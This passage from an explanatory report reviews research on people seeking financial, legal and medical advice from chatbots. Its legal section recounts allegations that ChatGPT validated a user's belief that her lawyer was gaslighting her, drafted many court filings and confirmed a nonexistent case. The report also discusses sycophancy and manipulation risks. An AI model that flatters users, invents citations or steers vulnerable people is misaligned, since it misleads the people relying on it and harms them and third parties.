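When users added that they didn't want to pay any management fees, costs stayed above the benchmark. A broader instruction to avoid poor diversification and active management worked better, but it requires users to know the common mistakes. About 95% of the answers included a disclaimer, typically advice to do their own research or consult an adviser.

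The set-up may explain part of this result. The researchers asked for a table with ticker symbols, the codes that identify listed investments, and this may have encouraged the models to name individual companies. A fund holding only shares is also an odd benchmark for a cautious 50-year-old. But *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan, 2026) found a similar pattern in daily stock recommendations from several models. The portfolios were undiversified, followed media attention and earned no statistically significant extra return. People probably get worse advice when they ask a chatbot which shares to buy than when they ask how to invest.

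Human advisers have biases too. In an experiment by Baeckström and Matkovskyy (2025), professional advisers strongly projected their own portfolios onto their clients, though older and more experienced advisers did so less. A chatbot has no portfolio to project, but its biases may do more damage in total because millions of people can receive the same biased advice.

### A lifetime of following the advice

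Choukhmane and colleagues asked 1,000 American adults to describe their finances to a chatbot and request advice on spending and investing. They then used these requests to simulate people who followed GPT-5.2's advice every year from age 22 until death, with realistic pay, job losses and market returns.

In one example, the simulated person is 22, earns $29,480 and has no savings. The computer draws a question that a real respondent of similar age and income wrote, and puts in the simulated person's figures. GPT-5.2 recommends an emergency fund, saving 15–30% of income and a broad index fund. A second model turns this into amounts: $22,847 to spend, $1,000 for safe assets and $5,633 for diversified shares. The computer then draws the year's pay changes and market returns, and repeats the process for age 23.

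The researchers compared the results with life-cycle theory, the standard economic account of saving. Under this theory, people should keep their spending fairly steady by saving while they work and drawing on the savings in retirement or after a setback. They should also usually hold fewer shares as they age, because they have fewer years of wages left to make up for losses.

By this standard, most respondents would have done better to follow the chatbot. A third of them held no shares, and in every age group more than 20% had less than $10,000 in financial wealth. If they followed GPT-5.2's advice, nearly everyone would own shares, mostly through diversified funds, and virtually everyone would have more than $10,000 by age 30. Choukhmane and colleagues got similar results with Gemini 3 Flash and the newer GPT-5.6 Terra.

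The advice was weaker on what to do with the savings. When simulated people lost their jobs, their income fell by roughly half and the advice cut their spending by about as much, even if they had plenty of cash. GPT-5.2 recommended building an emergency fund but mostly failed to recommend using it after a job loss. Its advice on spending in retirement was also too cautious. To reproduce the advice, the researchers had to assume a yearly discount factor of 1.044, which means valuing a given amount of satisfaction next year about 4% more than the same amount now, whereas most people value it less.

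The researchers also wrote a prompt that gave full details of the person's finances and explicitly mentioned life-cycle planning. It reduced these problems and lowered the discount factor to 0.99. Choukhmane told MIT Sloan that regular people don't write their prompts the way a finance professor does.

The quality of the question also affected people's simulated wealth. At age 60, it was around 5% higher when the questions were written by men, by people with more financial knowledge or by people who had used AI for financial advice before. According to Stanford Graduate School of Business, women more often used words such as "family" and "grocery", while men more often used words such as "portfolio" and "crypto" and got more aggressive investment advice.

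Choukhmane and colleagues separated the effect of wording from the model's response to gender by randomly adding a label such as "I am a man" to questions that didn't reveal the writer's gender. About two-thirds of the gap in recommended diversified share funds came from what men and women wrote, and one-third from the label. Fieberg and colleagues had found no evidence of gender discrimination, but the two results may be compatible. The overall gap in risky investments was about 3.5 percentage points, so the label may have accounted for only about one point, which Fieberg and colleagues could easily have missed with 64 profiles.

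The simulation assumes that people follow all of the advice every year, but real clients may ignore the dull parts about saving and act on the exciting ones. It also allows only one reply of at most 200 words, while a good adviser would ask questions first. The findings are still the best evidence that a general chatbot can help people who would otherwise get no advice.

### Too much weight on one answer

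An adviser also has to fit the advice to the client. Ross and Lo tested whether four GPT models do this by giving them 1,000 invented clients and a menu of 20 investment products. They trained a simpler statistical model to predict each recommendation from the client's age, income, savings, debts and other facts, and measured how much each fact contributed to the prediction.

If *s*₁, *s*₂ and so on are these contributions, as shares that add up to 1, the researchers' index of concentration is

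*s*₁² + *s*₂² + … + *s*ₖ²

The index would be 0.1 if ten facts counted equally and 1 if a single fact decided everything. For the amount GPT-4o put into shares, it was 0.78, with the client's stated risk tolerance accounting for 88% of the predictive weight. For the newer GPT-5.4, risk tolerance accounted for 55%, which is a clear improvement but still more than all the other facts combined.

Stated risk tolerance is how much risk a client says she is willing to take, but the rules on suitable advice also require an adviser to consider how much she can afford to take. A 63-year-old with modest savings may call herself an aggressive investor after several good years in the market, and Ross and Lo note that people tend to overstate their tolerance at such times. An adviser should ask how she would pay her bills if shares fell by 40%. A chatbot that mostly follows her self-description will give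 her a risky portfolio and a fluent explanation that mentions her age and income.

There are reasons to be careful with these percentages. Ross and Lo combined the clients' characteristics almost at random, so a 25-year-old could have millions in savings, and the weights might differ for realistic clients. Fieberg and colleagues consider a strong response to risk preferences broadly appropriate. Ross and Lo also didn't test human advisers, who might also rely heavily on the client's answer about risk. However, Choukhmane and colleagues cite a comparison in which language models were far more sensitive to risk preferences than individuals and professional advisers were.

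When Ross and Lo required the models to search the web for current market conditions, the portfolios became more diversified, but the GPT-5.4 models' recommendations became more alike from one client to the next.

If a client doesn't mention risk, the choice of chatbot may affect the advice. *Investor risk profiles of large language models* (2026) reports that GPT models leaned towards moderately aggressive investing by default and Llama towards caution, while Gemini took moderate risks and was the most consistent. Two people with identical finances could therefore be advised to take different levels of risk because they use different apps. There is no sign that anyone chose these defaults to sell investments. But an operator who wanted to sell riskier funds could get the chatbot to recommend them by encouraging clients to describe themselves as bolder than they are.

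### What a small yearly charge costs

Suppose the 35-year-old puts her £20,000 into a fund that charges 0.9% a year, although a fund with the same holdings charges 0.3%. Both earn 6% a year before charges. After 30 years she would have

£20,000 × 1.057³⁰ ≈ £105,500 in the cheaper fund

£20,000 × 1.051³⁰ ≈ £88,900 in the dearer one

The difference of 0.6 percentage points costs her about £16,600, or nearly 16% of what she could have had. The more expensive fund is a dominated choice, meaning it leaves her worse off than the cheaper one whatever the market does. Experimenters can use such funds to test whether a chatbot steers people, because no reasonable preference would explain choosing them.

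She is unlikely to notice the loss by looking at her returns. In the first year the extra charge is about £120, while an ordinary market swing of 15% changes the value of her fund by £3,000. Even 30 years of results wouldn't be enough to reveal it. If yearly returns typically vary by 15 percentage points around their average, her estimate of the fund's long-run return would still have a margin of error of about 2.7 points (15 divided by the square root of 30), more than four times the extra charge. The fund has also more than quadrupled her money, so she may well be grateful for the advice.

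She could catch the problem at the start by comparing the fund's charge with those of similar funds, if she knew that charges matter. Her account statements wouldn't show whether the chatbot had overlooked the cheaper fund or its operator had told it to leave that fund out.

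## AI in place of the lawyer

Bad legal advice often comes to light sooner than bad financial advice, because the other side in a dispute gains by finding the mistake. A saver who pays too much for a fund may never find out. But by the time a legal mistake is found, the person who followed the advice may have missed a deadline or filed a claim that is expensive to drop.

### What people ask

JUSTICE's *What AI Chatbots Can Teach Us About Unmet Legal Needs* reports the first large study of how the public uses chatbots for legal help. JUSTICE, a British legal charity, ran the study with the Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group. In December 2025 and January 2026 they surveyed 3,287 people in the UK through an online research panel, with quotas for age, gender and ethnicity. Of these, 1,428 had been in a legal dispute in the previous two years, and 233 of those, about one in six, had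 used a chatbot for help with it. An online panel may overstate that share. Among people with a dispute, 26% of those aged 18 to 24 had used a chatbot for help, compared with 10% of those aged 55 to 64.

Seventy-seven people shared their conversations. They most often asked about their rights, for instance over a tenancy deposit, a faulty product or a dismissal. Many wanted help with a letter. A bailiff had contacted one person about council tax on a home they had left months earlier, and they asked for a script to read out on the phone. Another person pasted in an email from their own solicitor and asked for it in "normal person language".

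Others wanted comfort. One query in JUSTICE's *One in six people with a legal problem turning to AI* (2026) came from a person who feared being sacked and felt "a little lost and powerless". The researchers worry that people who seek comfort and legal advice in the same conversation may get worse advice, since friendlier chatbots seem more likely to reinforce false beliefs.

Some participants used the chatbot to check the work of a lawyer they already had. Legal Futures' *People with legal problems turn to chatbots for emotional support* mentions a client who found it "very unprofessional" that the solicitor handling her property purchase had checked a building's height on Google Maps. A chatbot gives a cheap second opinion on an expert's work, but it relies only on the client's account.

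JUSTICE concludes that chatbots are supplementing other sources of help rather than replacing them. Only 6% of the chatbot users, about 14 people, relied on AI alone. Chatbot users drew on an average of 3.7 sources, compared with 1.9 for everyone else, but those sources include friends, search engines and government websites. Only 33.9% of chatbot users had sought a solicitor's advice, compared with 44.6% of the others. Some chatbot users who didn't will have had skilled help elsewhere, since chatbot users were somewhat more likely to go to Citizens Advice, a charity that gives free advice, or to a legal helpline.

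The difference in the use of solicitors doesn't show that chatbots led anyone to do without one. Chatbot users were younger, and their disputes may have been too small to justify a solicitor's fee. The researchers also haven't yet assessed the quality of the chatbots' replies or found out whether people acted on them. The Nuffield Foundation's evidence review *AI and justice* (2026) describes a similar problem across the justice system, where AI use is growing faster than independent evidence about its effects on the people it serves.

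### Why a legal mistake is hard to undo

Suppose a landlord in England sues a former tenant for £1,800 of damage to a flat. The tenant normally has 14 days to respond after receiving the details of the claim, or 28 if she first sends the court an acknowledgment. If she does neither, the landlord can ask for judgment without a hearing. If a chatbot explains the law on wear and tear very well but never asks when the papers arrived, it helps her less than a cruder answer that starts with that date.

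Her messages also go to someone who wants to use them against her. Some people in the JUSTICE study asked chatbots to make their letters friendlier and less confrontational. If she sends a friendlier draft that includes an apology for the stain on the carpet, the landlord can use it as an admission. A solicitor might have left the apology out, or put it in an offer to settle that the landlord generally couldn't show to the judge.

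Changing course can also be expensive. In larger civil cases in England, a claimant who drops the claim usually has to pay the defendant's costs up to that point. Georgetown Law's *GPT, Esquire* points out that American courts hold people without a lawyer to the same rules as lawyers. A litigant who followed a chatbot therefore can't expect the court to excuse the result.

Bad advice about a pension mostly hurts the person who follows it, but a hopeless lawsuit also hurts the opponent, who has to pay lawyers to answer it, and takes up a court's time.

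### An insurer's suit against OpenAI

The insurer Nippon Life (2026) sued OpenAI in a federal court in Chicago on 4 March to recover costs of this kind. The account that follows is largely the insurer's, and no court has tested most of it.

Graciela Dela Torre received disability benefits under her employer's insurance policy. When the insurer, Nippon Life, stopped paying, she sued. In January 2024 she settled, accepting a payment and giving up all further claims about the policy, and the court closed the case for good. A year later she wrote to her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement. He replied that she had signed a release and that the case could not be reopened.

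According to the complaint, she uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether she was being gaslighted. ChatGPT allegedly said she was. She dismissed her lawyers and on 22 January 2025 filed a motion to reopen the case. The insurer says ChatGPT drafted the motion, which she filed two days before the one-year deadline that federal rules set for the grounds she used. The judge denied it about three weeks later, writing that "her second thoughts are not a valid reason to reopen this lawsuit".

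Dela Torre then added Nippon Life to a separate lawsuit. By the time the insurer sued OpenAI, she had filed 44 motions, demands and similar papers in that case, all allegedly with ChatGPT's help. The insurer cites the papers' formatting as part of its evidence, including a scales-of-justice symbol that also appears in ChatGPT's answers.

It is hard to say how much of this ChatGPT caused, even if every allegation is true. Dela Torre already wanted to reopen the case when she uploaded the letter. But the chatbot's alleged answer gave her a reason to disbelieve her lawyer, whose advice the judge's ruling later supported. A friend might have given her the same answer, but few could have drafted dozens of court papers.

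Nippon Life claims that OpenAI induced her to break the settlement, helped her abuse the court's process and practised law in Illinois without a licence. The insurer wants US$300,000 in compensation and US$10 million in punitive damages, according to Canadian Lawyer's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America sues OpenAI for practising law*.

OpenAI asked the court in May 2026 to dismiss the suit. The company argued that ChatGPT is not a lawyer and does not practise law (RTÉ, *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit*). It added that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and use ChatGPT as a tool (The Law Reporters, *OpenAI Urges Court to Dismiss Insurer's Lawsuit Over Alleged AI Legal Advice*, 2026). OpenAI also argued that a system that predicts likely words cannot have the knowledge or intent that these claims require.

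Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses OpenAI of inconsistency because it also praises ChatGPT for widening access to justice. The two positions are easier to reconcile than he suggests, since a legal handbook is also useful and has no intentions. The comparison is weaker when ChatGPT processes a lawyer's letter to his client, comments on his motives and drafts her motion.

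The insurer replied that the defendant is OpenAI, which trained the product and is responsible for it. The insurer alleges that OpenAI knew of Dela Torre's conversations because it monitored chats. It also quoted OpenAI, which had described the AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 as "hyperfocused" on a goal. Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross* treats the dispute as a product liability case. A court taking that approach would largely avoid the puzzle about intent, because it would ask whether the design was unsafe for the people likely to use the product.

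The licensing claim rests on an Illinois statute from the mid-1800s, written to apply to unlicensed individuals. Illinois also has a 1917 statute that bars corporations from providing legal services. Kalish considers it the obvious one to use, but the insurer didn't rely on it. When he wrote on 9 October 2026, both sides had argued the motion to dismiss and the case was still pending.

The Illinois Supreme Court explained in 1841 that the licensing rule protected the client against "the mistakes, the ignorance, and unskillfulness of pretenders". In this suit, any damages would go to Dela Torre's opponent. If a lawyer had carelessly advised Dela Torre to reopen the case, she could have sued for negligence herself.

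Most of the alleged harm comes from wrong advice, but one allegation concerns influence. Nippon Life says OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users engaged in order to collect their data for training. If that is true, OpenAI had an interest in answers that kept Dela Torre in the conversation. Nippon Life would still have to show that this interest shaped what ChatGPT told her about the letter. A general tendency to agree with users could have produced the same answer without any commercial motive.

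### Invented cases and a growing number of claims

In April 2025 Dela Torre cited *Carr v. Gateway, Inc.* in a court filing, with a volume, page and year, as a decision about arbitration clauses. Nippon Life says that the case does not exist. The volume is real, but the pages at that citation contain two other disputes, one about unpaid overtime and one about a promotion. When asked whether it was familiar with the case, ChatGPT answered yes and produced a summary with the same citation.

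Legal citations follow a strict pattern, usually two names, a volume, a page and a year. A language model can complete this pattern convincingly even when no such case exists. Asking the same model to confirm the citation is a poor check, because it may complete the pattern again. Someone has to look the case up in a legal database to confirm that it exists, then read it to see whether it supports the argument.

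Trained lawyers make this mistake too. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a federal judge in New York fined lawyers who had submitted cases invented by ChatGPT. In *United States v. Heppner*, the federal judge Jed Rakoff (2026) observed that most of the decisions American courts had published on generative AI by February 2026 concerned misuse by lawyers. But published decisions are a poor guide to how common invented cases are, because they include only those that a judge or opponent noticed and a court thought worth writing about.

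Kalish cites two recent studies in which detection software flagged AI writing in over 18% of court filings by people without a lawyer, a share that has risen every year since ChatGPT's release. The software makes errors, and the figure doesn't measure how many filings contain invented cases. A flagged filing may be sound, and a chatbot may even help someone who writes poorly present a good claim better.

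In England and Wales, the number of county court claims rose 30%, from 319,242 in the last quarter of 2022 to 415,807 in the last quarter of 2025. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, so the timing is consistent with AI making it easier to sue, but JUSTICE points out that this is only a correlation. The starting figure was relatively low, and the courts were still recovering from the pandemic. Lenders and other companies also file many county court claims in bulk, which has little to do with people asking a chatbot about a dispute.

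Better evidence would show whether claims rose fastest among people without a lawyer, and whether courts rejected more of them. For now, JUSTICE passes on anecdotal reports that advice centres are struggling with the amount of AI-generated paperwork their clients bring in. That may be a burden even if AI has had little effect on the number of claims.

### Two ways to sell an AI lawyer

One way to keep invented cases out of court is to stop the system from suggesting cases at all, as Garfield.Law, a firm in England, does. The Solicitors Regulation Authority (SRA), which regulates solicitors in England and Wales, approved it in May 2025 as the first purely AI-based law firm, according to the Law Society of Ireland's *Safeguards essential in era of AI-driven law* (2025).

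Garfield helps businesses recover debts of up to £10,000 in the small claims court, according to Legal Futures' *SRA authorises first AI-only law firm*. A plumber whose customer hasn't paid an £800 invoice could use it to send a reminder and then a formal demand, and finally to file a claim. The first letter costs £2 and filing the claim costs £50, according to LawFuel's *SRA Approves UK's First AI-Only Law Firm*. Few solicitors could take on an £800 debt without using up much of it in fees.

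The software takes a step only if the client has approved it. That protects clients from a surprise lawsuit, but they may not be able to tell whether a step is wise. They are better protected by the named solicitors, who are responsible for everything the system produces and for anything that goes wrong, and by the insurance the firm must carry. The SRA also sought reassurance about confidentiality, conflicts of interest and how the firm checks the quality of its work.

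These conditions for approval don't show how well the service performs. Garfield's task is unusually narrow, because debt claims follow a set sequence and often turn on a few documents. The SRA has since authorised another AI firm, LawFairy, which the International Bar Association's *Future of law* mentions. Cheap debt recovery also affects the customer on the other side of the claim, who may have no lawyer and turn to a general chatbot for help.

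DoNotPay, an American subscription service, advertised itself as "the world's first robot lawyer". In September 2024 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) charged that the company had never tested whether its chatbot performed as well as a human lawyer, and had not hired lawyers to check the quality of its legal features. The FTC's final order, approved by five votes to none on 16 January 2025, required DoNotPay to pay $193,000 and notify people who had subscribed between 2021 and 2023. It also bars the company from advertising that its service performs like a real lawyer unless it has evidence. DoNotPay settled without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the ABA Journal's *'Robot lawyer' website DoNotPay settles FTC claims it couldn't deliver on promises*.

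Before Garfield could start, its regulator asked who would be responsible for the firm's work. The FTC acted against DoNotPay after it had sold its service for years, and mainly over its advertising. The FTC's order did not require a lawyer to take charge of the advice. A company could avoid this kind of action by promising less, without changing its chatbot. General chatbots already do something similar when they say they are not lawyers and then discuss the user's case.

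### Whether conversations with a chatbot are privileged

The statement that a chatbot is not a lawyer can also be used against the person who confides in it. Bradley Heppner, a business executive, learned that he was the target of a fraud investigation. He had lawyers, but on his own initiative he used Anthropic's chatbot Claude to prepare reports on his possible defence. When the FBI arrested him in November 2025, it searched his home and seized about 31 documents recording these exchanges. His lawyers argued that prosecutors had no right to read them.

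In February 2026 Rakoff ruled that lawyer-client privilege did not protect Heppner's exchanges with Claude. He believed no American court had faced the question before. Claude is not a lawyer, which was enough to defeat the claim. The exchanges were also not confidential, because Anthropic's privacy policy allowed it to collect what users typed, train its models on it and disclose it to third parties, including government authorities. The privilege also requires that the client was seeking legal advice, which Rakoff found a closer call. Heppner said he had meant to discuss the results with his lawyers, but they hadn't told him to use Claude, and Claude disclaims giving legal advice.

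Sending the documents to his lawyers afterwards didn't make Heppner's documents privileged. He had also typed in things his lawyers had told him, and Rakoff held that any privilege over that information ended when Heppner shared it with Claude and Anthropic. A separate rule, the work product doctrine, protects material prepared for a lawsuit. Rakoff held that it didn't apply, because the lawyers hadn't asked for the documents and the documents didn't reveal the lawyers' strategy.

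Lawyers disagree about the ruling. The NDNY Federal Court Bar Association's *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor* defends it on the ground that a person using a chatbot is talking to something outside the protected relationship. Curl and Kshirsagar (2026), in *AI and Privilege After United States v. Heppner*, call it flawed and warn that it threatens access to the legal help AI can provide. They ask whether a defendant who needs an AI translator to talk to a lawyer would lose the privilege too. The confidentiality argument does seem very broad, because clients routinely email their lawyers through companies that also store the messages and may have to hand them over.

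A week before Rakoff's written opinion, a federal court in Michigan reached the opposite result in *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a civil case, and protected material that a person without a lawyer had prepared with ChatGPT. The two rulings can be partly reconciled. The federal rule on work product in civil cases covers documents that a party or the party's lawyer prepares, and people who represent themselves have to plan their own case. Heppner had lawyers but was working without their direction.

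Washington Legal Foundation (2026) lists the questions Rakoff left open, including whether the answer would change if the tool were not public, if its privacy policy were different or if a lawyer had told the client to use it. He did suggest that if a lawyer had done so, Claude might arguably have counted as the lawyer's agent. An American trade secret case, *Trinidad v. OpenAI*, had a similar outcome on confidentiality. In January 2026, a California judge dismissed the claim of a woman who had developed her ideas in ChatGPT, because she had voluntarily shared them with a company that had no duty to keep them secret. Mondaq's *Trinidad v. OpenAI* predicts that parties in future trade secret cases will demand each other's chat histories.

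Under Rakoff's reasoning, a client like Dela Torre who uploads her lawyer's letter may lose privilege over its contents. The person in the British study who pasted in a solicitor's email did much the same thing, although English courts would apply their own rules.

People who are frank are the most exposed. Suppose an employee whose firm dismissed him for theft asks a chatbot whether he can sue. If he mentions that he took a laptop home and sold it, he may get realistic advice but also create a written confession that his employer can ask to see. If he leaves that out, the chatbot may encourage him to bring a claim he will lose. He could tell a lawyer the truth in confidence. The exception Rakoff suggested, for a client who uses a chatbot on a lawyer's instructions, can help him only if he already has a lawyer.

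## Why people follow advice from a chatbot

When deciding whether to act on advice, clients usually can't check its substance, so they have to rely on other signs, such as how sure it sounds, whether it fits what they already believed and who gave it. Chatbots write fluently and tend to sound confident. They also cost little or nothing and reply at once, often to people who are frightened or short of time. Researchers have tested some of these reasons for following advice much better than others.

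### Judging an answer by how it reads

Suppose someone asks ChatGPT and a lawyer about a ticket their father was given under "Section 5(1)(a) of the Road Traffic Offenses law" after he got stuck on a speed bump and blocked the road. ChatGPT repeats the name of the law and explains that the section forbids causing an unnecessary obstruction. The lawyer first questions whether the father was driving, since the message says he "rode" over the bump, then presumes that the ticket refers to the Road Traffic Regulation Act 1984 and describes a different offence. A layperson can't easily tell which answer is right, but ChatGPT's matches the wording of the question and raises no doubts about it.

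Schneiders, Hyde and colleagues (2025) put this case and 17 others to GPT-4o and three lawyers in the UK in *Objection Overruled!*. Laypeople then rated how confident they would feel acting on each answer, from 1 to 9. Fifty people who didn't know who had written the answers gave GPT-4o's an average of 7.23 and the lawyers' 6.74. A second group of 78 also rated GPT-4o's answers higher, but by less (7.08 against 6.82).

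Another 110 people tried to tell the two kinds of answer apart. Their scores imply that a typical participant, given one answer of each kind, would pick out the lawyer's 59% of the time, compared with 50% by guessing.

The preference for ChatGPT was consistent but small. The researchers didn't check whether the answers were correct, so the result doesn't show that people preferred worse advice. The study used only three lawyers, one of whom co-wrote the paper, so individual writing habits could explain part of the gap. ChatGPT's answers were shorter but used more complex language, and Schneiders and colleagues suggest that participants may have mistaken complexity for quality. They also point out that lawyers hedge because clients can sue them, while language models often sound overconfident.

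Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) found a similar preference with a much older model, GPT-3. For *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, they took patients' questions and doctors' replies from HealthTap, an online health platform, and had GPT-3 answer the same questions. Four physicians sorted GPT-3's answers by accuracy. The researchers then ran three experiments with 300 people in total. In one, 96 people rated the answers' trustworthiness from 1 to 5 without knowing the source. The accurate AI answers averaged 4.26, the inaccurate ones 4.06 and the doctors' 3.85. Only the accurate AI answers scored significantly higher than the doctors', so the safest reading is that people trusted inaccurate AI answers about as much as a doctor's. In a separate experiment, participants guessed the source correctly about half the time, no better than chance.

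The "inaccurate" answers include some that most of the physicians had marked only as "maybe" accurate, and those physicians knew that AI had written them. Six other physicians who didn't know the source found no significant difference in accuracy between the AI answers and the doctors'. The doctors' replies also included hurried notes with spelling mistakes, which would make the AI answers look better by comparison. Newer models make fewer medical errors than GPT-3, but nothing in this experiment suggests that laypeople would be better at spotting the errors that remain.

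One way people check advice is by comparing it with what they already believe. Landrum, Verma and Kehrberg (2026), in *Trusting Generative AI for Health Advice*, showed 1,502 American adults advice for a person with chest discomfort. Some read that the person should seek emergency care, as most people would expect. Others read that the person should treat it as acid reflux, because the circumstances made a heart attack unlikely. Both pieces of advice were accurate, but participants found the expected advice more credible. Whether advice was expected mattered about as much as whether it came from a nurse or an AI system, and sometimes more. This check fails when the client's expectation is wrong, which is when an expert is most useful.

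The quality of the argument may matter too. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, had investors choose between two funds after a conversation with either GPT-5 mini or a paid human adviser, and the chatbot influenced their choices more. Both used similar arguments, such as the funds' fees, and gave clear recommendations about equally often. But when GPT-5 mini rated the conversations for persuasiveness, the chatbot's scored much higher, and this accounted for a considerable share of its advantage. A check with another company's model produced similar results. The experiment can't rule out that some investors simply trusted the AI label.

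### Speed, price and fear

These experiments show participants a chatbot's answer and a professional's side by side, so they leave out waiting times and fees. In the legal study, the lawyers often took days or weeks to reply while ChatGPT answered almost instantly, but participants saw both kinds of answer on a screen within minutes.

Merkle's *AI Appreciation and Financial Advice* (2025) found, in three experiments with 1,176 participants and real payoffs, that people followed ChatGPT's investment recommendations more often than a financial professional's and were more satisfied with them. Yet most people chose the professional when they could pick their adviser. Merkle attributes this to people being unsure what AI could do until they saw its recommendations. If so, many people may first turn to a chatbot for its price and speed, and then be persuaded by the advice it gives.

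Fear is harder to study, because a researcher can't ethically put someone in danger of losing their home to see whose advice they take. Some people in the JUSTICE survey turned to chatbots for comfort as well as legal help, but the closest evidence comes from a German savings bank, where the only danger was a bad investment.

In *My Advisor, Her AI and Me*, Yang, Bauer and colleagues (2025) gave a bank's customers money to invest in personal loans. The customers made their first choices, received advice and then made their final choices. The advice came either from an AI system alone or from a banker who saw the system's risk assessment and then decided what to advise. The system, developed before chatbots became popular, predicted loan defaults and was right 73% of the time.

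Customers followed the advice more closely when the banker had the final say, especially on riskier loans. The banker's involvement didn't make the advice more accurate, since seven of the ten recommendations were right either way. A third group received the same joint advice but was told only that it came from a banker, and they followed it about as closely. So customers probably weren't reasoning that a banker and a computer together would make fewer mistakes. A follow-up online experiment suggested that they were influenced by emotional trust in the adviser.

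Yang and colleagues explain this with a theory of persuasion in which uncertain people pay less attention to a message's content and more to cues such as a reassuring source. On this account, fear should draw people towards a human adviser, if one is available. Someone who finds a lump at two in the morning may well prefer a doctor but have only a chatbot, whose prompt and sympathetic reply may provide some of the same reassurance. The experiment didn't test that last step, so it is only a plausible guess.

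### What the AI label changes

People usually trust advice less when they are told it comes from AI. In *Influence of believed AI involvement on the perception of digital medical advice*, Reis, Reis and Kunde (2024) showed 2,280 people the same medical answers, which ChatGPT had drafted and a physician had edited. They told some participants that a physician had written the answers, others that an AI chatbot had, and the rest that a physician had revised the chatbot's work. People who believed a physician was the sole author found the answers more reliable and more empathetic. They were also more willing to follow the advice in the second of the two studies, which added that question. The differences were modest, at most about a third of the usual spread in ratings.

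Landrum and colleagues found a bias in the same direction in July 2025, when chatbots were far more familiar. Their participants rated advice as more credible when it was attributed to a human nurse than to an "AI nurse" or ChatGPT. Mental health clinicians showed the bias too in *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert* (2025). They did about as well as chance at guessing whether an expert or AI had written psychological advice, but gave higher ratings to texts they believed an expert had written.

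Findings in finance are less consistent. FINRA's *Financial Professional or Artificial Intelligence?* (2024) describes a survey in which 37% of respondents trusted information about dividing up a portfolio when it came from a professional, and 30% when it came from AI. University of Auckland's *Do investors trust AI for stock market predictions?* (2024) reports that 3,600 Americans also responded more to forecasts from human analysts than to those from AI. Both results differ from Merkle's, but a forecast or information gives people less to judge than a full recommendation does.

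The results with and without labels are compatible because they measure different things. When the source is hidden, people can judge only the text, and ChatGPT writes convincing text. When only the label changes, the ratings reflect what people expect of the author. In the legal study, another 50 participants were told who had written each answer. They rated ChatGPT's answers at 7.42 and the lawyers' at 7.30, not a significant difference. The lawyers' answers apparently gained from being labelled, and ChatGPT's lost nothing. With only 50 people in each group, though, the evidence that the label changed the gap is weak.

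The American Marketing Association's *When Consumers Prefer Human Advice over AI* offers another explanation, based on a meta-analysis (a study that combines the results of many others). It reports that people rate human and AI advice about equally as bystanders, but prefer human advice when they have to make the decision themselves. This may be true on average, but some of the main experiments do not fit it well. Participants in Reis and colleagues' study judged other people's consultations and still favoured the physician, while Merkle's participants had their own payoffs at stake and followed ChatGPT.

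The studies with labels resemble ordinary use in one way, because anyone who opens ChatGPT knows that it is AI. But they assign the source at random, whereas real users have chosen a chatbot and probably trust it more than the average person does. Landrum and colleagues found that people who were more sceptical of medicine rated the AI nurse as more competent and the human nurse as less competent. Earlier research had linked this scepticism to delaying visits to a doctor. The people most likely to use a chatbot in place of a clinician may therefore be the least put off by the AI label.

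Adding a human doesn't always restore trust. Reis and colleagues' participants thought no better of the chatbot's advice when a physician had supposedly revised it. In *Public Perception of Physicians Who Use Artificial Intelligence* (2025), 1,276 adults rated physicians who used AI as less competent, trustworthy and empathetic, even when the physicians used it only for administration. The German bankers had clear authority over the advice, which may be why their customers didn't mind the AI. If so, an operator could get clients to follow its advice more closely by putting a human visibly in charge, even if that person didn't improve the advice.

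### What ratings show about behaviour

The participants in the legal and medical experiments had no ticket to contest or symptoms to treat, so they could say they would act on advice without facing the consequences. A real patient might be more careful and ask someone else, or might be desperate enough to follow an answer she only half believed.

As a small test of behaviour, Reis and colleagues let participants at the end of the second study save a link to the service that had supposedly produced the answers. Of those who thought it was a physician's service, 19.3% saved the link, compared with 18.5% of those who thought it was a chatbot. The AI label had lowered participants' stated willingness to follow the advice but made no detectable difference to their interest in the service. Saving a link is very different from taking a drug, so this is weak evidence of whether they would have followed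 the advice. It does suggest that people can express doubts about AI in a survey and still try it.

People who trust a chatbot may still not use the right part of its answer, as the Oxford trial of medical chatbots showed. Shekar and colleagues found no significant difference in how inclined people were to follow accurate AI answers, inaccurate ones or doctors' replies.

The evidence on behaviour is strongest in finance, where experimenters can attach real money to a choice. Merkle, Greubel and colleagues, and Yang and colleagues all did this, and each found that advice from AI or from a human changed what people chose. For health and law, the ratings support a narrower claim, that laypeople often see no reason to reject a bad answer.

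### What people tell a chatbot

People may confide more in a chatbot than in a human adviser even if they think it is less competent. Zaino's *AI Financial Advisors and the Surprising Ways We Put Trust in AI* describes research by Eric So of MIT and two colleagues in which participants consistently rated human advisers as more competent than AI. Participants were willing to tell a financial adviser about money trouble caused by a medical emergency, but less willing if the cause was frivolous spending. They were more willing to admit embarrassing things to AI because it wouldn't judge them.

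This openness can improve the advice, but it also gives the chatbot an unusually full picture of the client. Suppose a woman asks how to pay off a credit card, and over several weeks mentions that she is hiding the debt from her husband, that she takes medication for anxiety and that her employer has started disciplinary proceedings. The chatbot may know all of this, whereas a financial adviser, a doctor and a lawyer would each normally learn only one part and have a duty to keep it confidential.

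Someone who wanted to steer her could use every item. Her debt shows that she needs money quickly, her secrecy suggests that she won't ask her husband for a second opinion, and her anxiety suggests that a warning about losing her home would sway her. An adviser who wanted to help her would need to know much the same things.

### Whether tailoring makes a message more persuasive

The danger of this knowledge depends partly on whether messages tailored to a person persuade better than general ones, and the evidence on this is divided. In *The potential of generative AI for personalized persuasion at scale*, Matz, Teeny and colleagues (2024) had ChatGPT write messages matched to people's psychological profiles. Across four studies with 1,788 participants, the matched messages were significantly more influential than unmatched ones. *The persuasive effects of political microtargeting* (2024)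 found something similar with real political advertisements from Facebook. In two groups, of 440 and 804 people, participants rated an advertisement as more persuasive the better it matched their openness to new experiences. However, these ratings measured only how persuasive the advertisements seemed, so they have the same weakness as ratings of willingness to act.

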